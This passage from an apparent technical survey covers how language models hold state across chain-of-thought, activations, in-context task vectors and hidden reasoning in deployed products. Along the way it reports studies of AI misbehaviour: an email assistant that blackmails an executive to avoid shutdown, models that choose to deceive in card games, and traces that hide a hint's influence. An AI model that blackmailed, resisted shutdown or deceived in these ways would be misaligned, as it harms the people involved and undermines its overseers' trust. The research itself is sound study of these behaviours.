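Editing a trace can change the answer, or fail to change it, for reasons unrelated to where the state is. Cutting a trace removes information as well as reasoning. In *CRoS* (2026), models rewarded for traces whose removal changed the answer wrote only 316 to 350 tokens on average, compared with 1,890 when training rewarded correct answers alone, and their traces often never derived the final answer. Models rewarded for traces in which inserted mistakes changed the answer explored less and corrected themselves less. A model that notices an inserted mistake and recovers would fail that test even though it is reasoning well.

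Edits that insert foreign text can also be misleading. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses seven kinds of edit, including an extreme one that replaces a reasoning step with a random Wikipedia paragraph. No model would write such a paragraph there, and a model that ignores it might still depend heavily on its own sentences.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore let the model write the replacement. They keep everything before a sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and select continuations whose next sentence means something different. If $A$ is the outcome with the original sentence $S_i$ and $A'$ the outcome with a dissimilar replacement $T_i$, the sentence's importance is the distance between the two distributions of outcomes:

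$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

The model may bring the removed idea back a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues resample whenever this happens and count the attempts needed to keep the idea out, a number they call resilience. They then measure importance using only the traces where the idea stayed out.

Their main test was a fictional office in which an AI email assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each of four open models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times at every sentence. Sentences about the assistant's own survival were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts, and their importance was close to zero (0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that laid out a plan mattered more. Resampling gave no support for the idea that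 self-preservation drove the blackmail, though someone reading the traces could easily conclude that it did.

They also compared ways of inserting a sentence meant to discourage the model, such as one expressing doubt. The table shows the immediate effect on the text around the insertion in the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
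|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

Sentences taken from elsewhere and resampled sentences differed only modestly in how often they immediately changed the plan, especially for blackmail, but the final outcomes differed more. Sentences from elsewhere barely changed how often the model went on to blackmail or whistleblow, while resampled ones eliminated the behaviour for some targets. However, a resampled sentence may contain more than the content it was chosen for. One chosen for expressing doubt might also propose a different email, so the effect can't be credited to doubt alone.

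A second experiment shows that text can carry the influence of a hint it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and found 40 where the hint raised the rate of a wrong answer. For each, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, supplied the first few sentences of the trace and sampled 100 continuations. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they supplied more of the trace, and the rise was usually gradual. Only the supplied sentences could have carried the hint's influence. This is the strongest evidence for Levy and colleagues' claim that tokens can pass on state without explaining where it came from.

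### Following the odds, and why greedy replays prove nothing

Researchers can also follow the model's preference between answers as the trace grows, without altering it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, compute the log-odds between two answers at each token:

$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x_{1:t}) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x_{1:t})$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far, and each answer's probability is the total probability of the phrases that would express it. A value of 2 means that "yes" has 88 percent of the two answers' combined probability. By their definition, the model commits at the first token where its eventual answer leads by at least 2 and then stays ahead until the answer appears.

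Qwen3-4B filled in a five-line form, adding four numbers in stages, stating whether the total was even or odd, and finishing with a yes or no verdict. Two variants changed the wording, and a third asked which of two sums was larger. The model's preference between verdicts settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict on average, but only 3.5 to 13.7 tokens before it in a rerun with stricter formatting.

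Some of that lead comes from the form. Once the fourth line says "even", a reader also knows the verdict, a few tokens before the model writes it. The even-or-odd versions had leads of roughly that length in the rerun, 3.5 to 4.7 tokens. The comparison task gives better evidence of an early preference, because in the first run the model settled about five tokens into the form on average, before it could have written out both sums.

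The model can settle early on a wrong answer, as it did in eight comparison problems. An early preference also may not be visible at the time, since the definition relies on knowing the eventual answer. Zhang and colleagues tried instead declaring a commitment as soon as the lead reached 2 and its direction had held for three tokens. This rule predicted the eventual even-or-odd verdict only 51 to 52 percent of the time, while rules tuned on separate examples reached 90 to 100 percent across the tasks in the rerun.

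With greedy decoding, restarting the model from each point in its trace and checking whether it reaches the same answer doesn't measure commitment. The model always picks the same next token given the same text, so it reproduces the rest of the trace. A model that worked out its answer only on the last line would pass the test even when restarted from the first token.

A replay is informative only if something differs from the original run. The tester can sample at a higher temperature, demand an immediate answer or ask a different question, as in the forks used for secret numbers. These variations measure different things. A model halfway through a long multiplication may be wrong if it has to answer at once, even if nearly all of its sampled continuations reach the right product. They agree because the model multiplies reliably, not because it already has the product. Agreement among continuations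 therefore shows which answer the model is likely to reach. To find out what it can already report, the tester has to demand an immediate answer.

### Sentences that shift the outcome

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, sampled continuations to find where models become likely to deceive. They built five situations in which deception pays but nobody asks for it, such as a card game where a player can lie about the cards just played. The state of the game determines whether a claim is false, so nobody has to judge. After a given sentence, they sampled 50 continuations and computed the share that ended in deception. If $p_k$ is that share after sentence $k$, the shift is

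$$\Delta_k = p_k - p_{k-1}$$

They call a rise or fall of more than 0.3 a commitment juncture. With 50 continuations per point, 0.3 is about three standard errors. To save computation, they searched for the point where deception became more likely than not, then sampled more densely around the largest jump.

The share of deceptive traces with a sharp jump towards deception ranged from 16 percent in GPT-OSS 20B to 58 percent in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. These jumps came 57 to 67 percent of the way through the reasoning on average. In the other traces, the odds must have moved towards deception in smaller steps or favoured it from early on.

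The sentences at these jumps were also readable. Merrill and Srivastava showed people excerpts that ended just before the jump and excerpts that included it. Majority votes judged 26 percent of the excerpts deceptive without the jump and 79 percent with it. In these traces, the words that changed the odds seem to have had their ordinary meaning.

The researchers kept only starting points from which the model had produced both an honest and a deceptive trace, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome. These cases fit the deferred-choice account, in which the choice becomes part of the state once the model writes it. The correct answer to a math problem is fixed from the start, so a similar jump there may mean the model has finished a calculation.

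### Text, activations or both

The evidence suggests that the written reasoning holds the state when a problem needs more dependent steps than the model can do in one pass and later steps use a value that was altered in the text. It suggests that activations hold the state when the model can answer immediately without written reasoning, or when transplanting activations at meaningless tokens changes the answer.

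In most long traces, the model probably keeps state in both its activations and its written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues compared DeepSeek V3 solving the same chains of equations with written steps and with filler dots in their place. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the activations across the filler positions, in the same order as when the model answered in one pass. With written steps, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down. The model still computed each value internally, but once it had written the value, later steps could start from the written token.

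Text-only tests are most useful before the trace states the answer. After that, the model can copy the answer from the trace, so a stable answer no longer shows that the activations alone would have been enough to produce it.

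## How does a model hold which task it is doing?

A model that reads "hot → cold, tall → short, early →" will usually continue with "late", though no token in the prompt says that the task is to give the antonym. If the examples were "hot → chaud, tall → grand", the same last word would call for a French translation, so the task state must include which task the model is doing. The model has to infer this from the examples, an ability researchers call in-context learning. Some argue that the model condenses the examples into a single vector at one position, while others argue that information about the task stays spread over many tokens.

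### One vector for a task

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, argued that a model holds the task in a single vector. They ran a model on examples followed by an irrelevant query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and saved the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the activation at that arrow with the saved one. The second run had no examples and the first did not include "Corn", so the vector could only contribute information about the task in general. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this preserved about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy the models reached with the examples. With neither the examples nor the vector, accuracy was 10 to 20 percent.

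They also injected a vector for a different task while leaving the examples in place. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time, even though its later layers could still attend to the examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task. They gave a model examples with shuffled answers, from which it could not infer the task, then replaced one head's output with its average from properly matched examples. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the more that head mattered. In GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, they took the ten that mattered most and added up their average outputs for task $t$:

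$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

Adding this function vector at the last token of a prompt without examples raised GPT-J's accuracy across six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, and an equivalent vector raised Llama 2 70B's from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures cover only queries that the models answered correctly when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J almost never gave an antonym, but with the vector it gave one 68 percent of the time.

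The effect varied a great deal between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. The table shows how many combinations of model and task recovered a given share of the accuracy the model reached with five examples.

| Method | At least half recovered | At least 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 20% |
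| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

A few heads were not always enough to build a working function vector. In a Mistral model naming capital cities, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. A failed transfer doesn't prove that a model has no compact representation of the task, because the representation could be at another position or in several layers. But we can't assume that the early successes hold for language models in general.

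### A steady signal and a brief one

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, trained linear decoders to identify the task, out of 14, from the activation at each token of prompts such as "Q: true A: false". They also transplanted each activation into a prompt without examples to see whether the model would then do the task.

In three Gemma 3 models, the decoders identified the task almost perfectly at nearly all the formatting tokens ("Q", the colons, "A" and the line breaks) after one full example. The transplant worked mainly at the colon just before an answer, and on most tasks it had almost no effect elsewhere. The models therefore seem to form a usable representation of the task just before each answer, lose it while reading the next question, and then form it again.

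In a follow-up by Li and colleagues, moving activations from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer partly restored the task. Some of the earlier information was therefore usable, at least from a different position, which complicates their claim that the steady signal is inert.

More examples produced more effective vectors in 12 of the 14 tasks. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. On those two tasks, even with 32 examples, the vector recovered less than half of the models' accuracy with the examples present, perhaps because counting needs intermediate results that no single position holds. When a prompt required several different small tasks in a row, the vector supported only the first. Representations for the later tasks formed at the commas between answers, but transplanting these representations alone did not fully restore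 the tasks.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, argue that information about the task is spread across the examples. They gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of one of eight tasks. A probe at the last token of the examples identified the task 100 percent of the time, but replacing that token's activation with the average activation from another task never made the model switch tasks at any of the 28 layers. Setting the token's activation to zero in a middle layer left accuracy at 100 percent.

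Cheng and Zhang then replaced the activations at all the example tokens together, in layer 8. When the prompt's examples repeated words and the new activations came from prompts that capitalised words, the model capitalised 96 percent of the time. Replacing only the example outputs gave 94 percent, and replacing only the inputs gave zero. This was their showcase pair of tasks. Across all 56 pairs the average was 16.7 percent, and only seven pairs reached 50 percent. There was no transfer between capitalising a word and capitalising it with a full stop added, so they conclude that the example outputs encode a template for the answer's form and not an abstract task.

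Replacing the activations at every example token is nearly the same as replacing the examples themselves, because the later layers then have almost no other source of information about the original examples. The 96 percent shows that the model still uses the example outputs after layer 8, but it is weaker evidence on whether the model also condenses them.

The two sides are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because they looked at different tokens. Cheng and Zhang tried single replacements at the last token of the examples and the first token of the query, whereas Hendel and colleagues found their vector at the token right before the answer. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, which could connect the two results. The information would then start out spread over the examples,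 and the model would gather it where it has to answer, much as in the on-demand account.

### Decodable but not used

Probes can read information that a model doesn't use. Cheng and Zhang's result looks like an extreme case, with 100 percent decoding and 0 percent transfer at the same position.

A probe can identify the task even if the model has represented no rule. After "France → Paris", almost any later activation will reflect that the text is about countries, which is enough to tell the capitals task from the antonyms task. Li and colleagues checked for this with tasks that share a vocabulary, and decoding stayed accurate. Probes can also exploit format, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work in which highly accurate probes did so.

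A replacement that has no effect can also mislead. If ten positions each hold a copy of the task, changing one does nothing, although the model may be using them all. Cheng and Zhang's multi-position result suggests this kind of redundancy. So a null result at one position rules out only the claim that the model depends on that position alone.

The logit lens applies a model's final output step to activations from a middle layer to see which words they already make likely. According to *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), function vectors can make a model do a task even when the logit lens can't read that task from its activations.

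Reading a model's activations therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer than reading its text. If a decoder reads "antonyms" at every line break, a researcher can't use it to predict whether the next answer will be an antonym. Similarly, probes could read a rough count that the model failed to give in its output. In both cases the output is better evidence of what the model is doing.

### Designing the query so that the answer reveals the task

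A tester who sees only text can identify the task a model is performing if the rival tasks give different answers. Suppose a prompt uses "?" for an unknown arithmetic operation. The query "5 ? 3" gives 8 for addition and 15 for multiplication, but "2 ? 2" gives 4 for both, so it can't distinguish them. Three designs compare tasks in this way. The table gives the predictions that follow from each account's definition when many different queries follow the same examples.

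| Account | Labels reversed | One conflicting example | Task changes midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried-forward (one summary of the task) | All queries follow the reversed rule at about the same rate | Errors equally likely on all queries | All queries shift together |
| On-demand (the model consults examples for each query) | Queries that resemble an example flip first | Errors cluster on queries that resemble the odd example | Queries that resemble the new examples shift first |
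| Written-state (the model writes the rule down) | Answers follow the written rule | Answers follow the written rule | The old rule persists until the model writes a new one |
| Deferred-choice (the rule is open until an answer) | Branches differ, then stay with their first answer | Branches differ, then stay with their first answer | Branches differ, then stay with their first answer |

An average over all queries can't distinguish between the first two rows. The tester also has to run the same queries with consistent examples, because some queries are harder than others under any rule. It is safer to script the model's earlier replies, because its own wrong answers act as further examples. This happened in the N-back task, when models drifted to an easier rule.

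### Reversed labels

If the examples label every positive review NEG and every negative one POS, a model that takes its task from the examples should reverse its labels too. Krishna Kumar (2025) tested this in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. After eight reversed examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave the reversed label for 53 percent of sentences in a film-review dataset and the true label for 47 percent. With no examples, it gave the true label 90 percent of the time.

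Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't override the ordinary meaning of a label, and reports an override rate of exactly zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible with two labels, so any model would score zero. The more informative result is the 53 percent, which shows that the examples changed the model's answers substantially. The model may have reversed every label after some sets of examples and none after others, or it may have been inconsistent from one review to the next. Scoring each set of examples separately would show which.

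Eight examples may also have been too few. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the examples $x$ as evidence for one behaviour $c$ over the alternative $c'$:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(c)}{1-p(c)} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Suppose a behaviour starts with a probability of one in a thousand and each example doubles its odds. Its probability is then about 3 percent after five examples, 51 percent after ten and 97 percent after fifteen. In the version that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, later examples count for less than earlier ones. When Llama-3.1-8B picked up a persona from examples, its answers closely followed such a curve. A model that follows reversed labels half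 the time could be at the midpoint of one.

The shape of a learning curve is weak evidence about mechanism. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared transformers with state-space models, which must carry a summary of earlier input forward, and with hybrids of the two. On tasks that required understanding the context, all of them learned reversed labels and had qualitatively the same learning curve, although the transformers gained the most from extra examples.

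### Conflicting examples

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, corrupted only one of the examples given to four small Qwen and Llama models. The models had to work out an arithmetic operator in one task and learn invented words in the other. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58 in the operator task, and it still fell when there were seven correct examples alongside the corrupted one.

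When the corrupted example turned a right answer into a wrong one in the operator task, the wrong answer followed the corrupted operator 81 percent of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. In those cases, the models had adopted a rule that one example supported, rather than making random errors. The damage also depended on the corrupted example's place in the list, although every example was equally strong evidence.

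Both accounts in the first two rows of the table can explain this, because a summary can weight its examples unevenly. The results in *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) lean towards lookup for arbitrary pairings. Most failures there came from the model copying the wrong example's output, and recent examples had 43 percent more influence on tasks the model had little prior knowledge of.

### Changing the task midway

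To measure the effect of a task switch, *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) compares a model's score after a history of a different task with its score after a history of the same task. Earlier studies used a baseline with no history. A same-task history also provides useful examples, so part of the measured drop may come from losing that help and not from interference by the old task. Running both controls would separate the two effects.

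Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small transformers to predict the outputs of numerical functions and switched from linear to quadratic functions partway through the prompt. Quadratic predictions got worse as the number of preceding linear examples increased, and additional quadratic examples reduced the error with diminishing returns. Both a model that keeps a slowly changing summary and one that consults all the examples would produce this pattern, because the old examples are still in the context.

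In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a player matches cards by colour, shape or number, is told only whether each match was right, and must work out from this when the rule has changed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) argues that the test still works when a language model sees the full conversation history, because the rule never appears in it. The scoring separates errors where the player keeps using the old rule from lapses after the player has found the new one. The paper counts these lapses only after three correct answers in a row.

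*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests agents that choose between groups of equivalent tools. One group works reliably until, without notice, another becomes the reliable one. Ye forked each run at the change and kept the old group reliable in one branch as a control. The table gives the share of turns after the first fork in which the agent completed the job.

| Reliable group after the fork | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | MiMo V2.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
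|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (control) | 98% | 94% | 100% | 80% |
| One that had worked earlier | 100% | 75% | 99% | 74% |
| One that had never worked before | 87% | 66% | 60% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 may have scored highly without knowing which group was reliable, because a turn counted as complete even if the agent called every group. After the switch to a new group, only a quarter of its calls went to the right one. Spreading calls across groups is a reasonable way to hedge when extra calls carry no penalty.

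Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to change groups after a failure. Each model's score was the product of the shares of calls that went to the right group after each change. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models barely improved. The tool results were already in the context before the instruction was added, so GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek had the information they needed but weren't acting on it.

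A model can report that the user has changed the subject and still not act on the change. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) joined unrelated conversations and asked ten models whether the user had changed the subject and which earlier turns still mattered. On one set of chats, GPT-4o mini was among the best at spotting the change, yet it listed earlier turns as relevant at every change. Most models got worse at spotting changes the later they came in the conversation, but the decline was smaller for models that reason before answering.

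## Does a deployed system keep state outside the visible text?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers controlled everything the model received. A product such as ChatGPT or Claude Code uses software to assemble the model's context for each request. That software may put back reasoning the user never saw, replace old messages with a summary, add facts saved from earlier conversations, or give the model files to read. All of this reaches the model as tokens, so it is written state that the user can't see.

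### What the providers keep

Until recently, providers usually discarded hidden reasoning between turns. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5-era guide *Reasoning models*, input and output tokens carry over to the next step of a conversation, but reasoning tokens are discarded. For its open-weight GPT-OSS models, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers to remove earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer. Baldelli and colleagues assumed that reasoning was discarded this way when they argued that models need a private notebook to play Hangman.

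Newer models can use their reasoning from earlier turns. GPT-5.6 uses the available reasoning from all earlier turns by default, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, whereas earlier OpenAI models use only the current turn's. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists Opus models from 4.5, Sonnet models from 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and all the Fable and Mythos models as keeping reasoning from every turn. Google made a similar change with Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to a developer guide on DEV Community. These models can write a Hangman word in their reasoning and read it several turns later, as long as the developer's program sends the reasoning back.

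A developer's log of a conversation can contain state that the developer can't read. Each block of Claude's reasoning comes with a "signature", which contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. The developer's program returns the signature with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it. The readable text beside the signature is at most a summary by another model, and on recent models it is empty by default. OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning items, and Google's *Thought Signatures* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini.

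Providers also store conversations on their servers. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but that limit doesn't apply to responses attached to a "conversation" object. Google's Interactions API stores conversations for 55 days for paying customers and one day for others. Storage alone doesn't affect an answer. When a developer continues from a stored OpenAI response, the service puts the earlier conversation back into the context and bills for all of its input tokens again.

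The model may also receive less of a conversation than the user can see. Anthropic's servers and Claude Code can both compact a long conversation, and Anthropic's *Context windows* notes that chat apps can drop the oldest messages.

### The replay test

A tester can check whether hidden state affects an answer by copying the visible conversation into a fresh session and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, if a model says it has chosen a number from 1 to 10, the tester can ask for the number in both the original session and the copy.

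1. Save the complete log up to that point, including any encrypted reasoning.
2. Continue the complete log in 100 separate branches, each asking "Which number did you choose?"
3. Make a copy with only the visible messages, keeping them as separate turns, and ask the same question in 100 fresh sessions.
4. Use the same model version, system prompt, tools and reasoning effort throughout, and alternate the two kinds of request so that any change in the service affects both.
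5. Compare how often each number comes up.

If the complete log gives 7 in 97 branches and the visible copy gives it in 40, something outside the visible text is influencing the answer. Without hidden state, both sets of answers would come from one distribution. If its true rate of 7s were $p$, the difference between the two observed rates would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

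With $n = 100$ this is at most 0.07, so sampling noise could easily produce a gap of ten percentage points, but not one of 57.

The 100 branches must start from the same conversation. If the tester held 100 conversations and asked once in each, the hidden number could differ from one to the next. The answers might be spread out just as they are in the replays, even if the number was fixed within each conversation.

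Some services make the comparison easier by letting a developer withhold earlier reasoning while keeping the visible messages. On GPT-5.6, the developer can switch `reasoning.context` from `all_turns` to `current_turn`. With Claude, outside tool use, the developer can leave out the reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic bills reasoning blocks as input tokens only if Claude receives them, so if the full log and the copy without reasoning have the same input token count, Claude wasn't receiving any earlier reasoning.

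Sending the complete log from another account can spoil the test. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, reasoning blocks from Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 can be used only by the account that created them or one linked to it. If an unlinked account sends them, the service drops the reasoning without an error. A colleague who runs the test on a shared log may therefore find no difference between the two conditions, because both lack the reasoning. Replaying the log from the same account can also spoil the test, because saved memories about the user can enter both the original conversation and the replay. The tester should therefore repeat the replay from an account with no saved memories.

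A bug in Claude Code acted as an accidental replay test from 26 March to 10 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, once a session had been idle for over an hour, every later turn dropped all but the latest block of reasoning and kept the rest of the conversation. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, as one would expect if the model had been relying on its earlier reasoning.

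The same episode shows why the other settings matter. Until 7 April, Claude Code was also running the affected models at a lower default reasoning effort, so some complaints may have been unrelated to lost reasoning. A later instruction to write shorter replies lowered scores by 3 percent on one of Anthropic's evaluations. Anthropic's engineers needed over a week to find the cause of the bug, even with access to the code. An outside tester comparing March's answers with April's could easily have blamed the wrong change.

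Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one. The hidden reasoning may contain facts that the question doesn't touch, or the model may work out the same answer again from the visible text. The model may also give the same default answer each time, as GPT-OSS 120B often did with sarcoidosis. The tester should try several questions, including some whose answers the visible text doesn't determine.

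### What a cache hit shows

Response times can reveal that a service has kept something from an earlier request. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested this on 17 providers in September and October 2024. They asked for single-token replies, so that the response time was almost entirely prompt processing time. Each prompt was a string of 5,000 random letters, so it was practically impossible that anyone had sent the same opening before.

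For the slow condition, they timed a new random prompt. For the fast condition, they sent a random prompt 25 times to get it into the cache, then timed it once more. Where this revealed caching, they timed prompts that shared only the first 95 percent with an earlier one. The second prompt came first from the same user, then from another user in the same organisation, and finally from a user elsewhere. They collected 250 times for each condition and measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

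$$D = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right]$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of responses that arrived within time $t$. This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Response times vary with network traffic and server load, so the study counted a service as caching prompts only if the p-value was below $10^{-8}$.

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. An outsider could in principle have used those seven services to find out whether someone had recently sent a particular text. After they reported this, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

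A cache hit shows that the service reused a computation, not that the model remembers anything. A hit occurs only when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, and the cache adds no information to that text.

Gu and colleagues concluded from their audit that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, probably reads only from left to right, a detail OpenAI had not disclosed. The model responded faster to a prompt whose opening it had already processed, even when the ending was new. If it read in both directions, the new ending would have changed the activations at every earlier position, and the service couldn't have reused them.

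Timing tests are now often unnecessary, because OpenAI and Anthropic report the number of cached tokens with each response. Anyone repeating the test needs a new random prompt for each slow trial, since OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT-5.6* (2026) gives a cache lifetime of at least 30 minutes. An unexpected fall in cached tokens can also mean that the software has dropped or rewritten part of the hidden context. When the Claude Code bug removed old reasoning, later requests no longer matched the cached text, and Anthropic believes the resulting cache misses explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

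### Altering an agent's notes

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, for example to read and edit files. Many agents also keep notes. Suppose an agent has to update twelve files in order, has finished five, and recorded this in its notes. A tester can change "five" to "seven" in the notes, leave the files and the task unchanged, and see what the agent does next.

| Next action | Likely source of the state |
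|---|---|
| Starts on file 8 | The notes |
| Inspects the files, then starts on file 6 | The files |
| Starts on file 6 without inspecting anything | Earlier messages or hidden reasoning |

A control should reword the note but leave the number unchanged, to check whether any edit disrupts the agent. Replacing all the notes with those from another run is a stronger intervention, but the two sets may also differ in plans or level of detail, which makes it harder to tell which difference changed the agent's behaviour.

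On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's servers check that nothing before a reasoning block has changed. If a tester edits a note in an earlier message, the request fails unless the developer has opted to remove the affected reasoning. The agent then loses that reasoning as well as the original note. Anthropic added the check because people were editing conversations to make Claude reveal its reasoning, which they could use to train other models. The tester can avoid the problem by changing a notes file on disk and having the agent read it again, but the old version stays in the conversation.

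Restarting removes that old version. The tester opens a new session with the task, the files and the notes, and compares its success rate with that of an agent that continued without interruption. A third group should restart with the task and files but no notes, because an agent can often work out its progress from the files. The tester can calculate how much of the lost performance the notes recover, as with activation patching. If agents succeed 80 percent of the time without a restart, 30 percent after restarting without notes and 70 percent after restarting with them, the notes recover 40 of the 50 lost points.

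### Agents that lose their reasoning

Recent results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, come close to this comparison. An agent has to discover the rules by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The benchmark's standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes.

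In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the standard software, under which it worked out the game again before each move. When OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and replaced the cuts with compaction, it scored 38.3 percent and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra under both arrangements. The table gives some of the scores it published in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for a set of games that is not fully public.

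| Reasoning effort | Standard software, with the model's own notes | Reasoning retained, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

One of Astra's notes recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction it faced and that it was carrying nothing. Others listed planned moves in order. With notes like these, Astra scored 62.7 percent at the highest effort, so the notes held much of the state. But it did far better when it also kept its reasoning and a fuller history, especially at low effort. On the games it solved both ways, it used 49 percent fewer tokens when it kept the reasoning and fuller history.

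Neither experiment shows how much of the gain came from the hidden reasoning, because both also changed how the software handled long conversations. The bottom row of the table suggests that this handling may matter a great deal. The score there rose from 35.2 to 96.7 percent with reasoning set to "none", where the model may have had no hidden reasoning to retain. It's unclear what the setting did, though, because OpenAI lists it as unavailable for GPT-6 Astra. Running the games with the full history in both conditions and changing only `reasoning.context` would separate the two effects.

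## How should a test from outputs alone be designed and scored?

The ARC-AGI-3 comparisons changed two things at once, so they could not show which one raised the scores. Changing one thing at a time avoids that problem, but the test still can't distinguish between rival accounts that predict the same result. A tester should therefore look for inputs for which the accounts predict different outputs, and write down those predictions before collecting any answers.

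### From two accounts to one test

1. State each account precisely enough that it predicts how often the model will answer correctly.
2. Search for the inputs on which those predictions differ most.
3. Fix the predictions, the number of inputs and the scoring rule before running anything.
4. Add a control on which the accounts predict the same result.
5. Alternate test and control inputs, then calculate how strongly the answers favour one account.

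A model that answers 90 percent of ordinary boxes questions correctly could be handling removals in either of two ways. On a per-box account, it deletes a removed object only from the box that the text names. On the global account, which Tang and colleagues support, it marks the object as gone from every box. Ordinary texts can't separate the two accounts because no object is ever in two boxes. A test could instead put a pill and a key in Box 0 and a jar and a pill in Box 3, remove the pill from Box 0, and ask what Box 3 contains.

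| Instruction | Per-box account | Global account |
|---|---|---|
| Control: remove the key from Box 0 | 90% correct | 90% correct |
| Test: remove the pill from Box 0 | 90% correct | 60% correct |

The texts differ by one word, and the right answer is "jar and pill" in both. The 60 percent figure is based on the assumption that the mark makes the model omit the pill from Box 3 in a third of the texts it would otherwise get right. If the model also scored 60 percent on the control, the likely cause would be duplicate objects or removal sentences in general, and we would learn little about how removal works.

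The size of the disagreement determines how many answers the tester needs. If one account predicts a success rate of $p$, the other predicts $q$, and $p$ is correct, each answer adds on average

$$D = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of $p$. With 90 and 60 percent, $D$ is 0.226. With 90 and 85 percent it is only 0.011, and the tester would need about 415 answers to learn as much as from 20 in the first case.

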